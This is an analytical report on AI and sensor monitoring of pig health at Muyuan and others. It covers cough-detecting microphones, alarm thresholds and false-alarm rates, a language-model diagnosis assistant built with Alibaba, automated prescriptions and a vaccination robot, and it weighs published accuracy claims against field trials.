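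A model trained on 10,000 events from all the farms scored 80 percent, and one trained on 400,000 scored 92.4 percent. Beyond 700,000 events, the score hardly improved. The test events came from the same 14 farms as the training events, so the 92.4 percent score may not hold on other farms. Half of the test events were coughs, but coughs are a much smaller share of the sounds in a working pig house, so a larger share of the software's cough reports will be false there than in the test.

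### From coughs to an alarm

The software then converts the count into a rate, so that rooms with different numbers of pigs are comparable:

coughs per pig per hour = coughs counted ÷ (number of pigs × hours of recording)

Suppose a room holds 300 pigs and the system normally counts 720 coughs a day, or 0.10 per pig per hour. Suppose also that the daily rate has a standard deviation of 0.015. If the farm sets the alarm line three standard deviations above normal, the line is at 0.145. An infection then starts to spread:

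| Day | Coughs counted | Coughs per pig per hour | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 734 | 0.102 | No |
| 2 | 806 | 0.112 | No |
| 3 | 950 | 0.132 | No |
| 4 | 1,152 | 0.160 | Yes |

A threshold of two standard deviations, or 0.13, would have set off the alarm a day earlier, but it would also cause more false alarms. Roelofs (2026) describes the same trade-off for sensors on dairy cows, where raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more cases.

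The choice of baseline also matters. By day 4 the pigs are coughing 60 percent more than normal, but comparing each of the last three days only with the day before shows modest increases of 10, 18 and 21 percent. A baseline that includes the first days of an outbreak has a similar weakness, because a slow infection raises the threshold used to detect it.

SoundTalks converts its measurements into a score from 0 to 100, where a low score is bad. The monitor's light is green at 60 or above, yellow from 40 to 59 and red below 40. According to Farmers Weekly's *3 ways artificial intelligence can improve pig health*, each monitor covers a circle 20 metres across, which typically contains 250 to 350 finishing pigs or 500 to 550 newly weaned piglets.

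### Muyuan's cough monitor

The name of the cough-detecting device that Hu Yiyong mentioned to Li and Li translates roughly as "herd cough steward". *牧原：用数字科技激活现代畜牧业* (Daxiang News, 2026) reports that a sound monitoring system at the Zhengzhou breeding centre listens for coughs and sneezes around the clock and alerts staff as soon as it detects something abnormal. It also says that the inspection robots there travel back and forth on rails under the ceiling.

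The patrol robots may also detect coughing. Zhou Kehua, who runs a Muyuan farm in Wuhan, said in *Tech heralds clean, productive future for pig farms* (Cui, 2022) that the robots analyse the pigs' sounds to determine whether they are coughing, and can alert staff to check for particular diseases based on the pattern of the coughs.

A fixed microphone suits this job better than a moving one. If 30 pigs in a pen each cough 0.10 times an hour, the pen produces 72 coughs a day. A robot within range for 5 percent of the day would record about four of them, or about six if coughing rose by 60 percent. A difference that small could easily be chance. The robot could pool its recordings from a whole room, but it would still have far less data than a fixed microphone.

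The Zhengzhou site has more than 600,000 pigs, according to Daxiang News. If Muyuan's devices had the same range as SoundTalks monitors, covering the site would take between 1,100 and 2,400 devices. Muyuan could easily afford that many, since it has more than 3.3 million smart devices.

The system's accuracy is unknown. The public descriptions by Hu, Zhou Kehua and Daxiang News don't give an error rate, the number of outbreaks caught or missed, or a definition of an abnormal signal. Muyuan's buildings are similar to each other, which should reduce the loss of accuracy that Upadhyaya and colleagues found when they moved a model from one farm to another.

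Muyuan says that its air filters keep out influenza and PRRS, two of the main infections that make pigs cough. If they do, dust, ammonia or faulty fans will cause a larger share of the increases in coughing. An alarm would then be less likely to mean disease, but it could still be useful, because a ventilation fault in a sealed building can be dangerous.

### Two to three days' warning

The most specific public claim about sound monitoring in China concerns a farm in Jilin province owned by another producer, COFCO Joycome. AgroSpectrum Asia reports that iFlytek's software, in use at the farm, can pick out abnormal pig sounds from background noise. This supposedly reveals disease "up to two to three days ahead of conventional observation methods". The article names no study, disease or number of pigs. The figure is also a maximum, so the typical warning could be much shorter.

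The closest match comes from SoundTalks, in a study with a large Spanish producer described by the trade magazine Pig Progress. One of the producer's best caregivers responded to coughing episodes 2.6 days faster, on average, with the monitors than under the farm's normal routine. That routine already included tracking feed and water, so the comparison was reasonably demanding. But the study involved a single caregiver and measured how soon that person acted. Someone who responds to every alert will act early in real outbreaks and also act when there is no outbreak, so the study would need to report both to show that the alerts were accurate.

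The drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, which markets SoundTalks, advertises intervention "up to five days earlier than normal". That figure may come from one of the experiments used to promote the product, which compared pigs treated at the earliest alert with pigs treated five and ten days later. If so, the researchers chose the five-day gap, and it doesn't show how much earlier SoundTalks detects illness than farm staff do.

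It is biologically plausible that sound could give an early warning of disease. *豚の音声センサの開発とそれを活用した豚呼吸器病の検出* (Japan Finance Corporation, 2021) summarises a Japanese experiment in which researchers infected five-week-old piglets with the PRRS virus. Each piglet wore a sensor at the base of its ear and a small microphone near its mouth. The recordings differed clearly from normal three days after infection, while obvious breathing problems appeared only after about seven. But a ceiling microphone probably can't record the subtle changes in breathing that a microphone near a piglet's mouth can.

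Any figure for lead time also depends on how closely people were watching the pigs. Muyuan told the Chinese business publication 21CBR, in the article that Eastmoney republished, that each of its vets is nominally responsible for 4,000 sows and the 100,000 pigs they produce a year, but that covering even 10 percent of the pigs would be a good result. A system can much more easily detect coughing two days before a vet who rarely sees a given pen than two days before a worker who walks past it every morning. A lead of two or three days is believable for a contagious cough on a farm with few staff, but nobody has publicly shown that iFlytek's system achieves it.

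### What farm trials have found

A good trial would run on many farms, hide the alerts from staff, and have vets examine and test the pigs on a fixed schedule, whether or not an alarm had gone off. The results could then show how many outbreaks the system caught, how many it missed and how often it raised a false alarm. Each published trial covers only part of this.

*Validation of a Swine Cough Monitoring System Under Field Conditions* (Garrido, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest scores. The researchers, two of whom work for the Brazilian company PecSmart, tested its commercial monitor on one farm with 256 pigs. Over six days, an observer stood by the pens and noted every cough. This is better than labelling recordings afterwards, which tends to miss some. To get enough coughs, the observer walked through each pen clapping to stir up the pigs, waited a minute, then began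 counting. The software recognised 98.6 percent of 1,110 coughs and correctly rejected 99.7 percent of other sounds.

The test was easier than detecting coughs on a working farm. More than half of the sounds that weren't coughs came from public collections and included car horns, sirens and dogs barking, which are easier to tell from a cough than a pig's grunt or a banging gate. All the coughs came from the same farm as the training data. Nobody examined the pigs for illness, so the test didn't measure how well the system detects disease.

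Garrido and colleagues point out that even an error rate of 0.3 percent produces many false coughs. If the software classified every second of the day separately, it would report about 260 false coughs per microphone, while sixteen pigs coughing 0.10 times an hour each produce only 38 real ones a day. PecSmart's software first discards the seconds that are unlikely to contain a cough, so the actual number of false coughs should be lower. A steady stream of them would do little harm because it would become part of the baseline. The danger is a change in the noise, for example when a feeder starts to rattle.

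Another test produced much lower scores than Garrido and colleagues' test. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Pig Coughs* used recordings from 49 fattening pigs in Thailand. The software detected coughs with 72 percent accuracy, and farmers reached 69 percent. The difference between the two tests is so large that a cough detector's accuracy means little without a description of the sounds used to test it.

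Papers also cite one product's accuracy figures as evidence for another. *AI-Based Respiratory Monitoring-Guided Evaluation of Rottlerin Therapy for PRRS* (2026) used SoundTalks to judge a treatment on commercial farms. As evidence that SoundTalks is reliable, the paper cites a cough detector with 99.6 percent accuracy and 99.7 percent specificity, but those figures are for PecSmart's system, which uses different software.

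*Monitoring of Respiratory Disease Patterns in a Multimicrobially Infected Pig Population* (Eddicks, Feicht and colleagues, 2024) is the most informative trial comparing alarms with actual infection. Three of the eight researchers work for Boehringer Ingelheim. The team followed two batches of newly weaned piglets, 1,039 animals in all, for 39 days each on a German farm with a history of respiratory disease. Two SoundTalks monitors recorded continuously with their warning lights disabled, so the investigator who scored the pigs' coughing did not know the monitors' results. The team also tested saliva and air for five viruses and bacteria.

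The one serious episode of coughing came in the second batch. Both monitors raised an alert on day 19, the day before the investigator recorded the worst coughing, at 1.26 bouts per 100 pigs per minute, or about 0.76 bouts per pig per hour. The score got worse as the amount of influenza virus in the samples rose, which suggests that influenza caused the outbreak. The trial did not record when the farm's own staff would have noticed it.

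In the first batch, the monitors showed yellow on 10 of the 39 days, but the investigator heard only mild coughing, never more than 0.4 bouts per 100 pigs per minute. Those alerts may have been false alarms, or the monitors may have picked up a small problem near the entrance that the investigator missed during a short morning visit. Across both batches, the monitors' scores and the investigator's were only moderately correlated, at about −0.47. Some disagreement is natural because the monitors covered 24 hours and the investigator only a few minutes.

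One serious outbreak is far too few to estimate how many the system would miss. Even a system that caught all of its first ten outbreaks might still miss about a quarter of outbreaks in the long run.

Researchers can infect pigs deliberately instead of waiting for outbreaks. Polson and Alonso, who both work for Boehringer Ingelheim, infected three pigs in every pen with *Mycoplasma* and the PRRS virus, then compared the monitors' scores with weekly laboratory tests (*Relationship between Respiratory Health Status ReHS and PCR Ct values*, 2024). In *Pilot Room-Level Acoustic and Physiological Monitoring of Respiratory Disturbance in Pigs* (2026), researchers kept 40 pigs in two rooms and exposed the pigs in one room to the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. The infected room had more coughing, and a score that combined sound with physical measurements distinguished the two rooms from day 8.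 But each group had only one room, so any other difference between the rooms could have contributed to the result. The researchers recommend tests on commercial farms before routine use.

Earlier work leaves the same gap. *Industry 4.0 and Precision Livestock Farming (PLF)* describes one of the first experiments, in which researchers made pigs cough in a laboratory by having them inhale citric acid. Their software identified 92 percent of the coughs. In 2023, the literature review *Can We Reliably Detect Respiratory Diseases through Precision Farming?* found only one study with a low risk of bias in which a system performed well in field conditions when tested against reliable evidence of disease, and that study had a small sample.

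### What sound leaves out

A ceiling microphone doesn't reveal which pig coughed, so someone still has to walk in and find the sick pigs. The cough rate is also the same whether thirty pigs cough once each, which suggests an infection is spreading through the room, or one pig coughs thirty times, which suggests a single animal needs treatment.

Several microphones can help locate a cough by comparing when the sound reaches each of them. According to *Welfare Health and Productivity in Commercial Pig Herds* (2021), such systems can locate an outbreak to within a pen. *Novel Method for Detecting Coughing Pigs with Audio-Visual Multimodality* (2024) combined sound with a camera and mapped four days of coughs in a pig house with 23 animals. Most of the coughs in the camera's view came from the right-hand side, probably because more pigs rested there, away from a bright corridor. A cluster of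 coughs on such a map can therefore reflect where the pigs prefer to lie.

It is also unclear how well sound can identify which disease a pig has. *Advances in Audio Classification and Artificial Intelligence for Respiratory Health* (Sharifuzzaman, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which software distinguished three pig diseases by sound with 91 percent accuracy, which gives some support to Zhou Kehua's remark about cough patterns. This appears to be the small study that the 2023 review accepted. But Eddicks and colleagues needed laboratory tests to identify influenza, and write that current monitoring systems can't tell one pathogen from another.

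Infected pigs don't always cough. On the German farm, two-thirds of the saliva samples contained *Actinobacillus pleuropneumoniae*, a bacterium that can cause severe pneumonia, but its presence did not match any pattern of illness. A cough monitor can't detect an infection in pigs that aren't coughing, even if the infection later makes them ill.

Many serious diseases affect other parts of the body. Porcine epidemic diarrhoea can kill every piglet in a litter in the first week of life. It turns dung grey and makes it resemble wet cement, and Muyuan uses a language model to check photographs of dung for these signs. African swine fever usually begins with a high fever and loss of appetite, so a cough monitor is poorly suited to catching the disease that led Muyuan to seal its buildings. Lameness and bitten tails don't cause coughing either. Pigs squeal when hurt or frightened, and the same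 microphones could record that, but a system built to count coughs classifies squeals as "other sounds".

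## From sensor readings to alarms and diagnoses

Muyuan's devices send their readings to a data platform hosted by Alibaba Cloud. Software can then alert staff to something abnormal, and a language model can suggest which disease is responsible, though that suggestion can be wrong even when the alarm is right.

### What counts as a device

The company's 3.3 million devices track more than 4,800 indicators, according to Li and Li. Their 2 billion readings a day work out to about 600 per device, or one every two and a half minutes, which is an ordinary rate for a thermometer or an automatic feeder. It is unclear how many of the indicators describe the pigs and how many describe the air, the feed or the machinery.

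Patrol robots are probably a very small share of the devices. Xinhua lists climate control, feeding, measurement and patrol among the systems at the Zhengzhou breeding centre, which has 56,000 connected devices. The centre has about 600,000 pigs, or one device for every 11 pigs, close to the company-wide average of one for every 12. Assuming each robot serves 600 pigs, the centre would need about 1,000 robots, less than 2 percent of its devices. Even if each robot served only 100 pigs, robots would make up about a tenth of the devices.

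Tracking thousands of indicators can produce frequent false alarms. If a farm tracked all 4,800 and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off a false alarm on a given day, the farm would get about five false alarms a day. Software therefore has to combine or rank the indicators before it alerts anyone. It is unclear how Muyuan's software does this.

### Why most alarms can be false

Three numbers measure how well an alarm works. Sensitivity is the share of sick animals that it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy animals that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged animals that are sick, which matters to the worker who has to check them.

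In this hypothetical example, a batch has 600 pigs, of which 1 percent are sick, and the alarm has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. Muyuan has not given these figures for its system.

| | Sick pigs | Healthy pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5.4 | 29.7 |
| Not flagged | 0.6 | 564.3 |
| Total | 6 | 594 |

The alarm flags about 5 sick pigs and 30 healthy ones, so only about 15 percent of its alarms are right. It makes a mistake with just one healthy pig in 20, but there are 99 healthy pigs for every sick one. The general formula is:

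positive predictive value = (sensitivity × share sick) ÷ [sensitivity × share sick + (1 − specificity) × share healthy]

The same alarm becomes far more reliable during an outbreak:

| Share of pigs that are sick | Sick pigs flagged | Healthy pigs flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 30.0 | 2% |
| 1% | 5.4 | 29.7 | 15% |
| 5% | 27.0 | 28.5 | 49% |
| 20% | 108.0 | 24.0 | 82% |

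A company could therefore test its system during an outbreak, report that four in five alarms were right, and still sell a product whose alarms are mostly false on a healthy farm. With 1 percent of the pigs sick, the specificity would have to rise to about 99.1 percent for half of the alarms to be right.

Gao Tong told the Beijing conference that Muyuan can now often detect illness before symptoms appear, according to Lim. This is possible in principle because a pig may eat slightly less or run a mild fever before a person notices anything. But a pig in the first hours of an illness differs little from a healthy one, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch it will usually flag more healthy pigs too.

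An alarm that is right 15 percent of the time can still be worth having. A worker who checks the 35 flagged pigs finds five of the six sick ones without examining the other 565. Muyuan's average pay is roughly 1 yuan a minute, so a two-minute check costs about 2 yuan. If finding a sick pig early saved 100 yuan, a check would pay for itself whenever the pig had more than a 2 percent chance of being sick.

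A Muyuan vet nominally covers farms that produce 100,000 pigs a year, which means about 50,000 growing pigs at a time. One round with this alarm would flag about 2,900 of them, and checking each for two minutes would take almost 100 hours. Either farm workers would have to do most of the checking, or the company would have to raise the alarm threshold and miss more cases. Workers who find nothing wrong six times out of seven may also start to ignore the alarms.

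The same arithmetic applies to whole batches, but "sick" needs a different definition. If each pig has a 1 percent chance of being ill, a batch of 600 will almost always contain at least one sick pig, so staff would learn almost nothing from an alarm that meant only that. A useful batch alarm has to detect something rarer, such as a spreading infection.

### Second readings and second sensors

The simplest way to remove false alarms is to measure again. If the errors in the readings are independent, a healthy pig has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time and only a 0.25 percent chance of two in a row. The example then changes as follows:

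| Rule for raising an alarm | Sick pigs flagged, of 6 | Healthy pigs flagged, of 594 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 5.4 | 29.7 | 15% |
| Either of two readings | 5.9 | 57.9 | 9% |
| Both of two readings | 4.9 | 1.5 | 77% |
| At least two of three readings | 5.8 | 4.3 | 58% |

Requiring two positive readings removes almost all the false alarms but misses about one more sick pig in every two batches. Taking three readings and requiring two positives gives fewer false alarms and misses fewer sick pigs than a single reading. A robot that passes each pen many times a day could do this with little extra work if it recognised the same pig each time.

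But the errors often aren't independent. If dried manure hides a pig's fever from the thermal camera, it will probably still hide it ten minutes later. A healthy pig whose ears are hot because it sleeps under a heater will look feverish on every patrol. Suppose that half of the healthy pigs flagged once get flagged again, while the second reading still catches 90 percent of the sick ones. About 15 healthy pigs then pass both checks, and 25 percent of alarms are correct instead of 77 percent. If every false alarm recurs, 14 percent are correct, slightly worse than with a single reading, because the second check removes some sick pigs and no healthy ones.

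Waiting longer between readings helps with temporary errors, such as those caused by wet skin. For lasting errors, such as those caused by manure on the skin, a different kind of sensor is better. Feed intake is a natural choice because a feeder's measurements don't depend on the skin, and Norton (2026) describes changes in feeding and drinking as early-warning signals of stress and disease.

Even a fairly poor second sensor can help a lot. Suppose that a feeder that recognises each pig flags 70 percent of the sick ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the healthy ones. If the system raises an alarm only when both the camera and the feeder flag a pig, and their errors are independent, it flags 3.8 sick pigs and 3.0 healthy ones. More than half of its alarms are right, but it now misses over a third of the sick pigs.

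Hot weather can undo the gain from using two sensors, because healthy pigs in a hot room have warmer skin and eat less. If the feeder flags 60 percent of the healthy pigs that the camera has wrongly flagged, both sensors wrongly flag about 18 pigs, and the share of correct alarms falls below 18 percent. A third sensor that measured how long pigs lie down would have the same weakness, since pigs also lie down more in the heat. Climate control reduces the problem in Muyuan's buildings, but a broken fan would bring it back throughout a room. The software should then report a ventilation fault instead of hundreds of sick pigs.

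### The assistant built with Alibaba

When an alarm signals that something may be wrong, staff need to find out what. Muyuan and Alibaba Cloud announced a program to help with this on 1 June 2026, along with their partnership. The program runs on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, and farm staff use it through a phone app called Xiaomu Assistant.

Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Launches Qwen3.7-Plus, AI Swine Diagnosis Assistant and Model Studio CLI* describes a program that combines 18 types of structured data (data stored in fixed fields), including the pigs' posture, their medical history and the conditions in the building. Workers can add a voice note or a photograph of the pen. The program assesses the pigs for respiratory, digestive and infectious diseases and writes a report with a diagnosis and a cost-benefit analysis.

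Posture is the most interesting of the three examples because it may link the patrol robots to the diagnosis. The robots may supply it directly if it comes from cameras, but if a worker types it in, the robots and the assistant may be largely separate.

The program also uses what Eastmoney calls the diagnostic "skills" of Muyuan's frontline vets. In current AI systems, a skill is usually a set of written instructions that a model loads when they are relevant. For diarrhoea, the instructions might tell the model to check the pigs' age, how fast the problem spread and whether the sows were vaccinated. This lets the company change the advice without retraining the model, but a mistake in the instructions can reach every farm at once.

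The cost analysis could change what the program recommends. At the average price in the first half of 2026, a 120-kilogram pig sold for about 1,250 yuan, while a newborn piglet is worth far less. The same treatment could be worthwhile for the larger pig but not for an equally ill piglet. Alibaba Cloud doesn't explain which costs the program counts.

Liu Genyue, an algorithm engineer at Muyuan, told Daxiang News that the company began developing its pig-farming model, Zhu Xiaomu, in 2024, tried it on more than 1,000 of its farms in 2025 and opened it to other Chinese producers in June 2026. But Eastmoney reported that month that Xiaomu Assistant had been running for only two months. Most likely, Muyuan already had a general question-and-answer model and added the diagnostic program in the spring of 2026. The year of trials may therefore provide little evidence about the diagnoses.

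Workers often film the pigs with their phones on their rounds of the pig houses, and Daxiang News reports that this footage is basic training data for the model. The footage's value depends on whether its labels come from laboratory results or workers' guesses.

Li and Li watched Wang Jun, a vet at one of the Neixiang farms, ask the assistant what to do about nursery pigs that were eating less. It replied with an analysis of the symptoms and a plan for dealing with them. Wang said vets used to wait for a more experienced colleague or search through manuals. Many infections reduce appetite, and so do a hot room, a blocked drinker and a change of feed. The most useful answer is therefore a good list of things to check, which a language model can supply without identifying the cause.

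Muyuan is trying to store its vets' experience in software, as is iFLYHG. According to Ma (2026), in *iFlytek utilizes large AI models in pig farming*, iFLYHG converts the knowledge of veteran vets and breeders into algorithms, and its system combines data from different brands of equipment.

### Diagnosing diarrhoea from a photograph

The company's main example is porcine epidemic diarrhoea (PED), which can kill whole litters in their first week. The coronavirus that causes it destroys the lining of the small intestine, so the piglets can't absorb milk and die of dehydration. The virus spreads quickly between farrowing pens on boots, tools and hands, so a delay of a few hours can mean losing many litters.

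When a worker sees diarrhoea and photographs the pen, the assistant checks the photo for the grey, cement-like dung of porcine epidemic diarrhoea (PED) and proposes a response. The worker doesn't have to wait for a vet, who may be on another farm.

The grey dung may be easy to see in a photograph, as Eastmoney's article says, but that doesn't mean a photograph can identify the virus. Transmissible gastroenteritis, caused by a different coronavirus, looks so similar to PED that vets need a laboratory test to tell them apart. Rotavirus and the bacterium *E. coli* also cause diarrhoea in young piglets. In nursing piglets, PED can also cause watery, yellowish diarrhoea, which a program that relied on the grey colour would miss.

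Other information can narrow the possibilities. If sows and piglets of all ages fall ill within a day or two, a new virus is more likely than *E. coli*, which mostly affects the young. The assistant has the animals' medical history and may have their ages, so it could in principle reason this way, and these data may be more informative than the picture.

A provisional diagnosis is still useful, because the first steps are the same for several of these diseases. Workers can close off the room, change their boots and keep the piglets warm and drinking while a laboratory tests a sample. But a program that confused *E. coli* with the PED virus could recommend the wrong medicine for a whole room, because antibiotics can help only against the first.

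### From 20 minutes to seconds

Muyuan and Alibaba Cloud promote the assistant mainly for its speed, saying it cuts the time needed for a batch of 600 pigs from 20 minutes to seconds. Eastmoney reports that efficiency rose more than a hundredfold, which implies 12 seconds or less. *牧原，引导养殖业找回确定性* (2026), a company-friendly column on the Chinese technology site DoNews, states that diagnosing a batch used to take several hours. The 20 minutes and the several hours may refer to different tasks, such as reviewing the records and working out a full diagnosis.

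The gain in speed matters even if the old check was only a review of records. A vet nominally covers 50,000 pigs, or about 83 batches. At 20 minutes each, reviewing every batch would take 28 hours, so nobody could do it daily. Reviewing a tenth would take just under three hours, which fits the company's remark that a vet does well to cover 10 percent. At 12 seconds per batch, software could review all 83 in 17 minutes.

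But the figure measures only how long the program takes to answer, not whether the answer is right. A program that reported "healthy" for every batch would be faster, and if 5 percent of batches had a spreading infection, it would be right 95 percent of the time while missing every outbreak. To judge the assistant, a buyer would need its sensitivity and specificity for each disease, which neither Eastmoney nor Alibaba Cloud provides.

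Faster review can also produce more false alarms. A vet who reviews eight batches a day with a specificity of 95 percent raises at most one false alarm every two or three days, while a program with the same specificity that reviews 83 batches a day raises about four every day. The program also catches outbreaks in the 75 batches that nobody used to check, so the extra false alarms may well be worth it, but the farm needs people to follow up the alarms.

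### How to test the diagnoses

General-purpose language models have three weaknesses in this field, according to *LivestockMind*, a presentation on a language model for livestock health (Guo, 2026). The models produce answers that authoritative veterinary sources don't support, what they learned in training is hard to tie to a particular textbook or a farm's own records, and their veterinary reasoning is weak. Guo's remedies include having the model retrieve relevant passages before it answers, training it further on veterinary material, and logging each step so that people can see how it reached its conclusion.

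Muyuan has good material for the first two remedies. The DoNews column reports that the company trained its model with a library of 100,000 cases, and the vets' written instructions give the model guidance to follow. But retrieval can't correct a misread photograph. If the model mistakes wet feed on the floor for diarrhoea, it will retrieve accurate passages about diarrhoea.

*Toward smart health monitoring* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as moving from analysing text towards combining several kinds of data. A test of such a system has to include real images and sensor readings. Veterinary exam questions would be a poor test because they describe the important signs in words and usually have one correct answer, whereas a farm worker may send a dark photograph of a pen in which three pigs have different illnesses, or in which none is ill.

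As with the camera systems, a fair test would use cases from new farms. Laboratory tests would establish the correct diagnosis. Vets and the model would receive the same information, without the laboratory results. The cases would include healthy pigs, and "insufficient evidence" would be an acceptable answer for the model.

A small test would also leave the model's accuracy uncertain. If the model were right in 90 of 100 cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 94 percent. If only ten of those cases were PED, the estimate for that disease would be very rough. Muyuan could run a much larger test cheaply if enough of its 100,000 cases have laboratory results, though it is unclear how many do.

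The company would also need to keep the model's suggestions out of the confirmed diagnoses used to test it. If a worker accepts the model's diagnosis of PED and records it, the case may later enter the library as confirmed. A model tested on such records would score well for repeating its earlier diagnoses, even if they were wrong.

### The work of a senior veterinarian

Muyuan wants to solve a real shortage of vets. Ma and colleagues write that vets in China often look after several farms, and that a lack of licensed vets makes timely care harder. They add that a vet who travels between farms may carry infection, a risk that diagnosis by phone avoids.

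By Muyuan's own figures, at one vet for every 100,000 pigs produced each year, sales of 78 million pigs would require about 780 vets. If each vet can manage only a tenth of that load, the company would need about 7,800, or nearly 6 percent of its workforce. Niu Min says it takes five years to train a competent vet, so closing the gap by hiring would be slow.

The DoNews column makes a broader case for the model. Production costs at Muyuan's farms differ by as much as 4 yuan per kilogram, or 480 yuan for a 120-kilogram pig, although the farms use the same standards, breeds and feed. The column attributes the difference to experience, such as how quickly a manager notices that pigs are behaving abnormally. If that is right, giving every new worker access to expert advice could be worth a great deal. But farms may also differ in their buildings, local climate and history of disease, which an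 app cannot equalise.

The label "senior veterinarian", which Species Unite attributes to the robots' maker, implies more than a store of knowledge. Much of a pig vet's work is physical:

| Task | Robots and assistant | Person on the farm |
|---|---|---|
| Review the records of every batch | In seconds | Too slow to do daily |
| Look at the pigs | Through cameras and photographs | Yes |
| Suggest likely diseases and treatments | Yes, with unknown accuracy | Yes, depending on training |
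| Feel a swollen joint or listen to the lungs | No | Yes |
| Take blood, saliva or dung samples | No | Yes |
| Open a dead pig and examine its organs | No | A vet or trained worker |

Vets can often settle a diagnosis by opening a dead pig. For example, *Mycoplasma hyopneumoniae* and *Actinobacillus pleuropneumoniae* can both make pigs cough, but they damage the lungs differently. The first usually leaves firm, dark patches in the lower front parts, while the second often causes areas of bleeding and dead tissue further back. A vet can see the difference in minutes, but cameras in the pen cannot see the lungs.

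Laboratory work has also become faster. *共筑动物健康与食品安全！* (2026), a report on a veterinary diagnostics conference held in Zhengzhou in June, mentions pen-side tests based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR and machines that prepare samples and detect a virus's genetic material automatically. Ma and colleagues call for more work on devices that can give a definite diagnosis. A language model could choose which of these tests to run and then interpret the result. Someone would still have to catch the pig and take the sample, but wouldn't need ten years of training to do it.

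Experienced vets also recognise when they don't know, and when several diseases fit the signs, they may refuse to name one until laboratory results arrive. Eastmoney reports that Muyuan's employees jokingly compare the model to a bodhisattva, a Buddhist holy figure, because it grants every request. That habit is risky in diagnosis. African swine fever, for example, can start with the same fever and poor appetite as much milder infections, and a confident wrong answer could leave it to spread through a six-storey building.

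For now, the assistant is more like a well-read colleague on the telephone than a senior vet. It can advise someone standing in the pen, and may do so better than a tired junior employee with a manual. The patrol robots are even less like a senior vet, because their known job is to collect readings. The DoNews column, though enthusiastic, also concedes that the model can't replace people, and says it shortens the time a beginner needs to become skilled.

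## What happens after an alarm, and whether pigs get healthier

An alarm helps a pig only if something then changes in its pen. At Muyuan, software can adjust the air and feed automatically, but people still do most of the examining, treating and moving of the animals.

### Who acts on an alarm

At the Zhengzhou breeding centre, a control system automatically runs the sprays, sliding windows and heating, and the feeding system changes each batch's ration as the pigs grow, according to Daxiang News. But cough alerts go to staff, who have to deal with them. Staff can look at the pigs through glass from a corridor outside the pig houses without carrying infection in, but they can't take a temperature or feel a swollen joint from there.

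| Response | Who or what decides | Who or what carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust air flow, sprays or heating | Software, using settings that people chose | Motors and valves |
| Change the feed | Software | Automatic feeders |
| Check a pen | Staff, after an alert | A worker |
| Treat a pig or a batch | Software drafts a prescription, but who approves it is unclear | A worker |
| Move a sick pig to a separate pen | Unclear | A worker |
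| Kill a sick pig | Unclear | Probably a worker |

Muyuan's founder, Qin Yinglin, made the strongest claim about automation in July 2026, when he said that the company's AI model now writes prescriptions for sick pigs automatically. *稳稳端牢中国人的"肉盘子"* (Li and Li, 2026), the profile that quotes him, also describes a plan to turn AI from an auxiliary tool into a "digital employee". Chinese rules require a licensed vet to prescribe the stronger animal medicines, so a vet presumably still approves those prescriptions.

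That approval may involve little scrutiny. If 1 percent of the 50,000 growing pigs that a Muyuan vet nominally covers needed treatment on a given day, the vet would have 500 draft prescriptions to check, which would take nearly 17 hours at two minutes each. Prescribing for whole batches would reduce the number to 83 at most, which is one reason to medicate pigs in groups.

Farms usually medicate a group through its drinking water. If 6 of 600 pigs are sick, 99 percent of those medicated aren't sick. Sick pigs also tend to drink less, so they may get too small a dose. Injecting only the sick pigs uses much less medicine, but someone has to find and catch each one.

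Better monitoring could therefore lower or raise antibiotic use. Use falls if staff stop an outbreak while only a few pigs are infected, and rises if they medicate the whole room after every alert. Much depends on whether someone confirms the alarm before treatment starts.

### A robot that injects pigs

Robots can already do some of the physical work. Researchers at the Beijing Academy of Agriculture and Forestry Sciences have built one that vaccinates pigs, though it has no known link to Muyuan's system. *中国科学家造出"打针机器人"* (Kuai Keji, 2026) describes a wheeled machine with laser navigation, a depth camera and a six-jointed arm. The robot waits until a pig has its head in the trough, then moves behind the pig and finds the injection site in the muscle near the base of the tail. It delivers the vaccine with a high-pressure jet instead of a needle. Each injection takes a few seconds, and the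 battery lasts eight hours.

This benefits the pig because nobody has to chase or restrain it, and no needle can break off in its muscle or carry blood from one animal to the next.

The robot's injections succeeded 93.3 percent of the time, so it would miss about 40 pigs in a batch of 600. Pigs get more than ten vaccinations between weaning and slaughter. If a pig needs twelve and each attempt is independent, its chance of getting them all is 0.933¹², or about 44 percent. Repeating each failed injection once would raise that to about 95 percent, provided the robot can detect the failures. It is unclear whether "success" means that the jet hit the right spot or that the pig received the full dose.

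The robot suits farms that keep pigs in individual stalls, which are too narrow for a pig to turn around in and are mostly used for sows. Growing pigs, which get the vaccinations that Kuai Keji mentions, usually live in group pens, where another pig can push in or the target can walk away. The same arm could in principle inject medicine after an alarm, but the robot relies on pigs standing still at the trough, and a feverish pig often stops eating.

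### Saving the herd or the sick pig

A farm that finds a sick pig early can treat it, isolate it or kill it. On purely financial grounds, treatment is worthwhile if:

chance that treatment saves the pig × value of the pig > cost of medicine and labour + expected cost of infecting others

This calculation does not include what the pig feels. The pig's value also depends on the price of pork, so whether a similar pig is worth saving can change from year to year.

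Suppose a weak newborn piglet would die without help, but 100 minutes of extra care would give it an even chance of reaching slaughter. At Muyuan's average pay, that care would cost about 100 yuan. *High-tech Hog Companies Enjoy Dip in Feed Prices* cites a survey that found ordinary farms in Shandong spent about 965 yuan on feed to raise a pig to 120 kilograms in early 2025. Muyuan Foods' *2025 Annual Report* gives the average Chinese pig price that year as 14.44 yuan per kilogram. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *成本最低的牧原亏得也狠*, puts the low point of the first half of 2026 at 9.69 yuan.

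| Price per kilogram | Sale price minus feed | Half of that, for an even chance of survival | After 100 yuan of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.44 yuan (2025 average) | 768 yuan | 384 yuan | +284 yuan |
| 10.40 yuan (Muyuan, first half of 2026) | 283 yuan | 142 yuan | +42 yuan |
| 9.69 yuan (low point) | 198 yuan | 99 yuan | −1 yuan |

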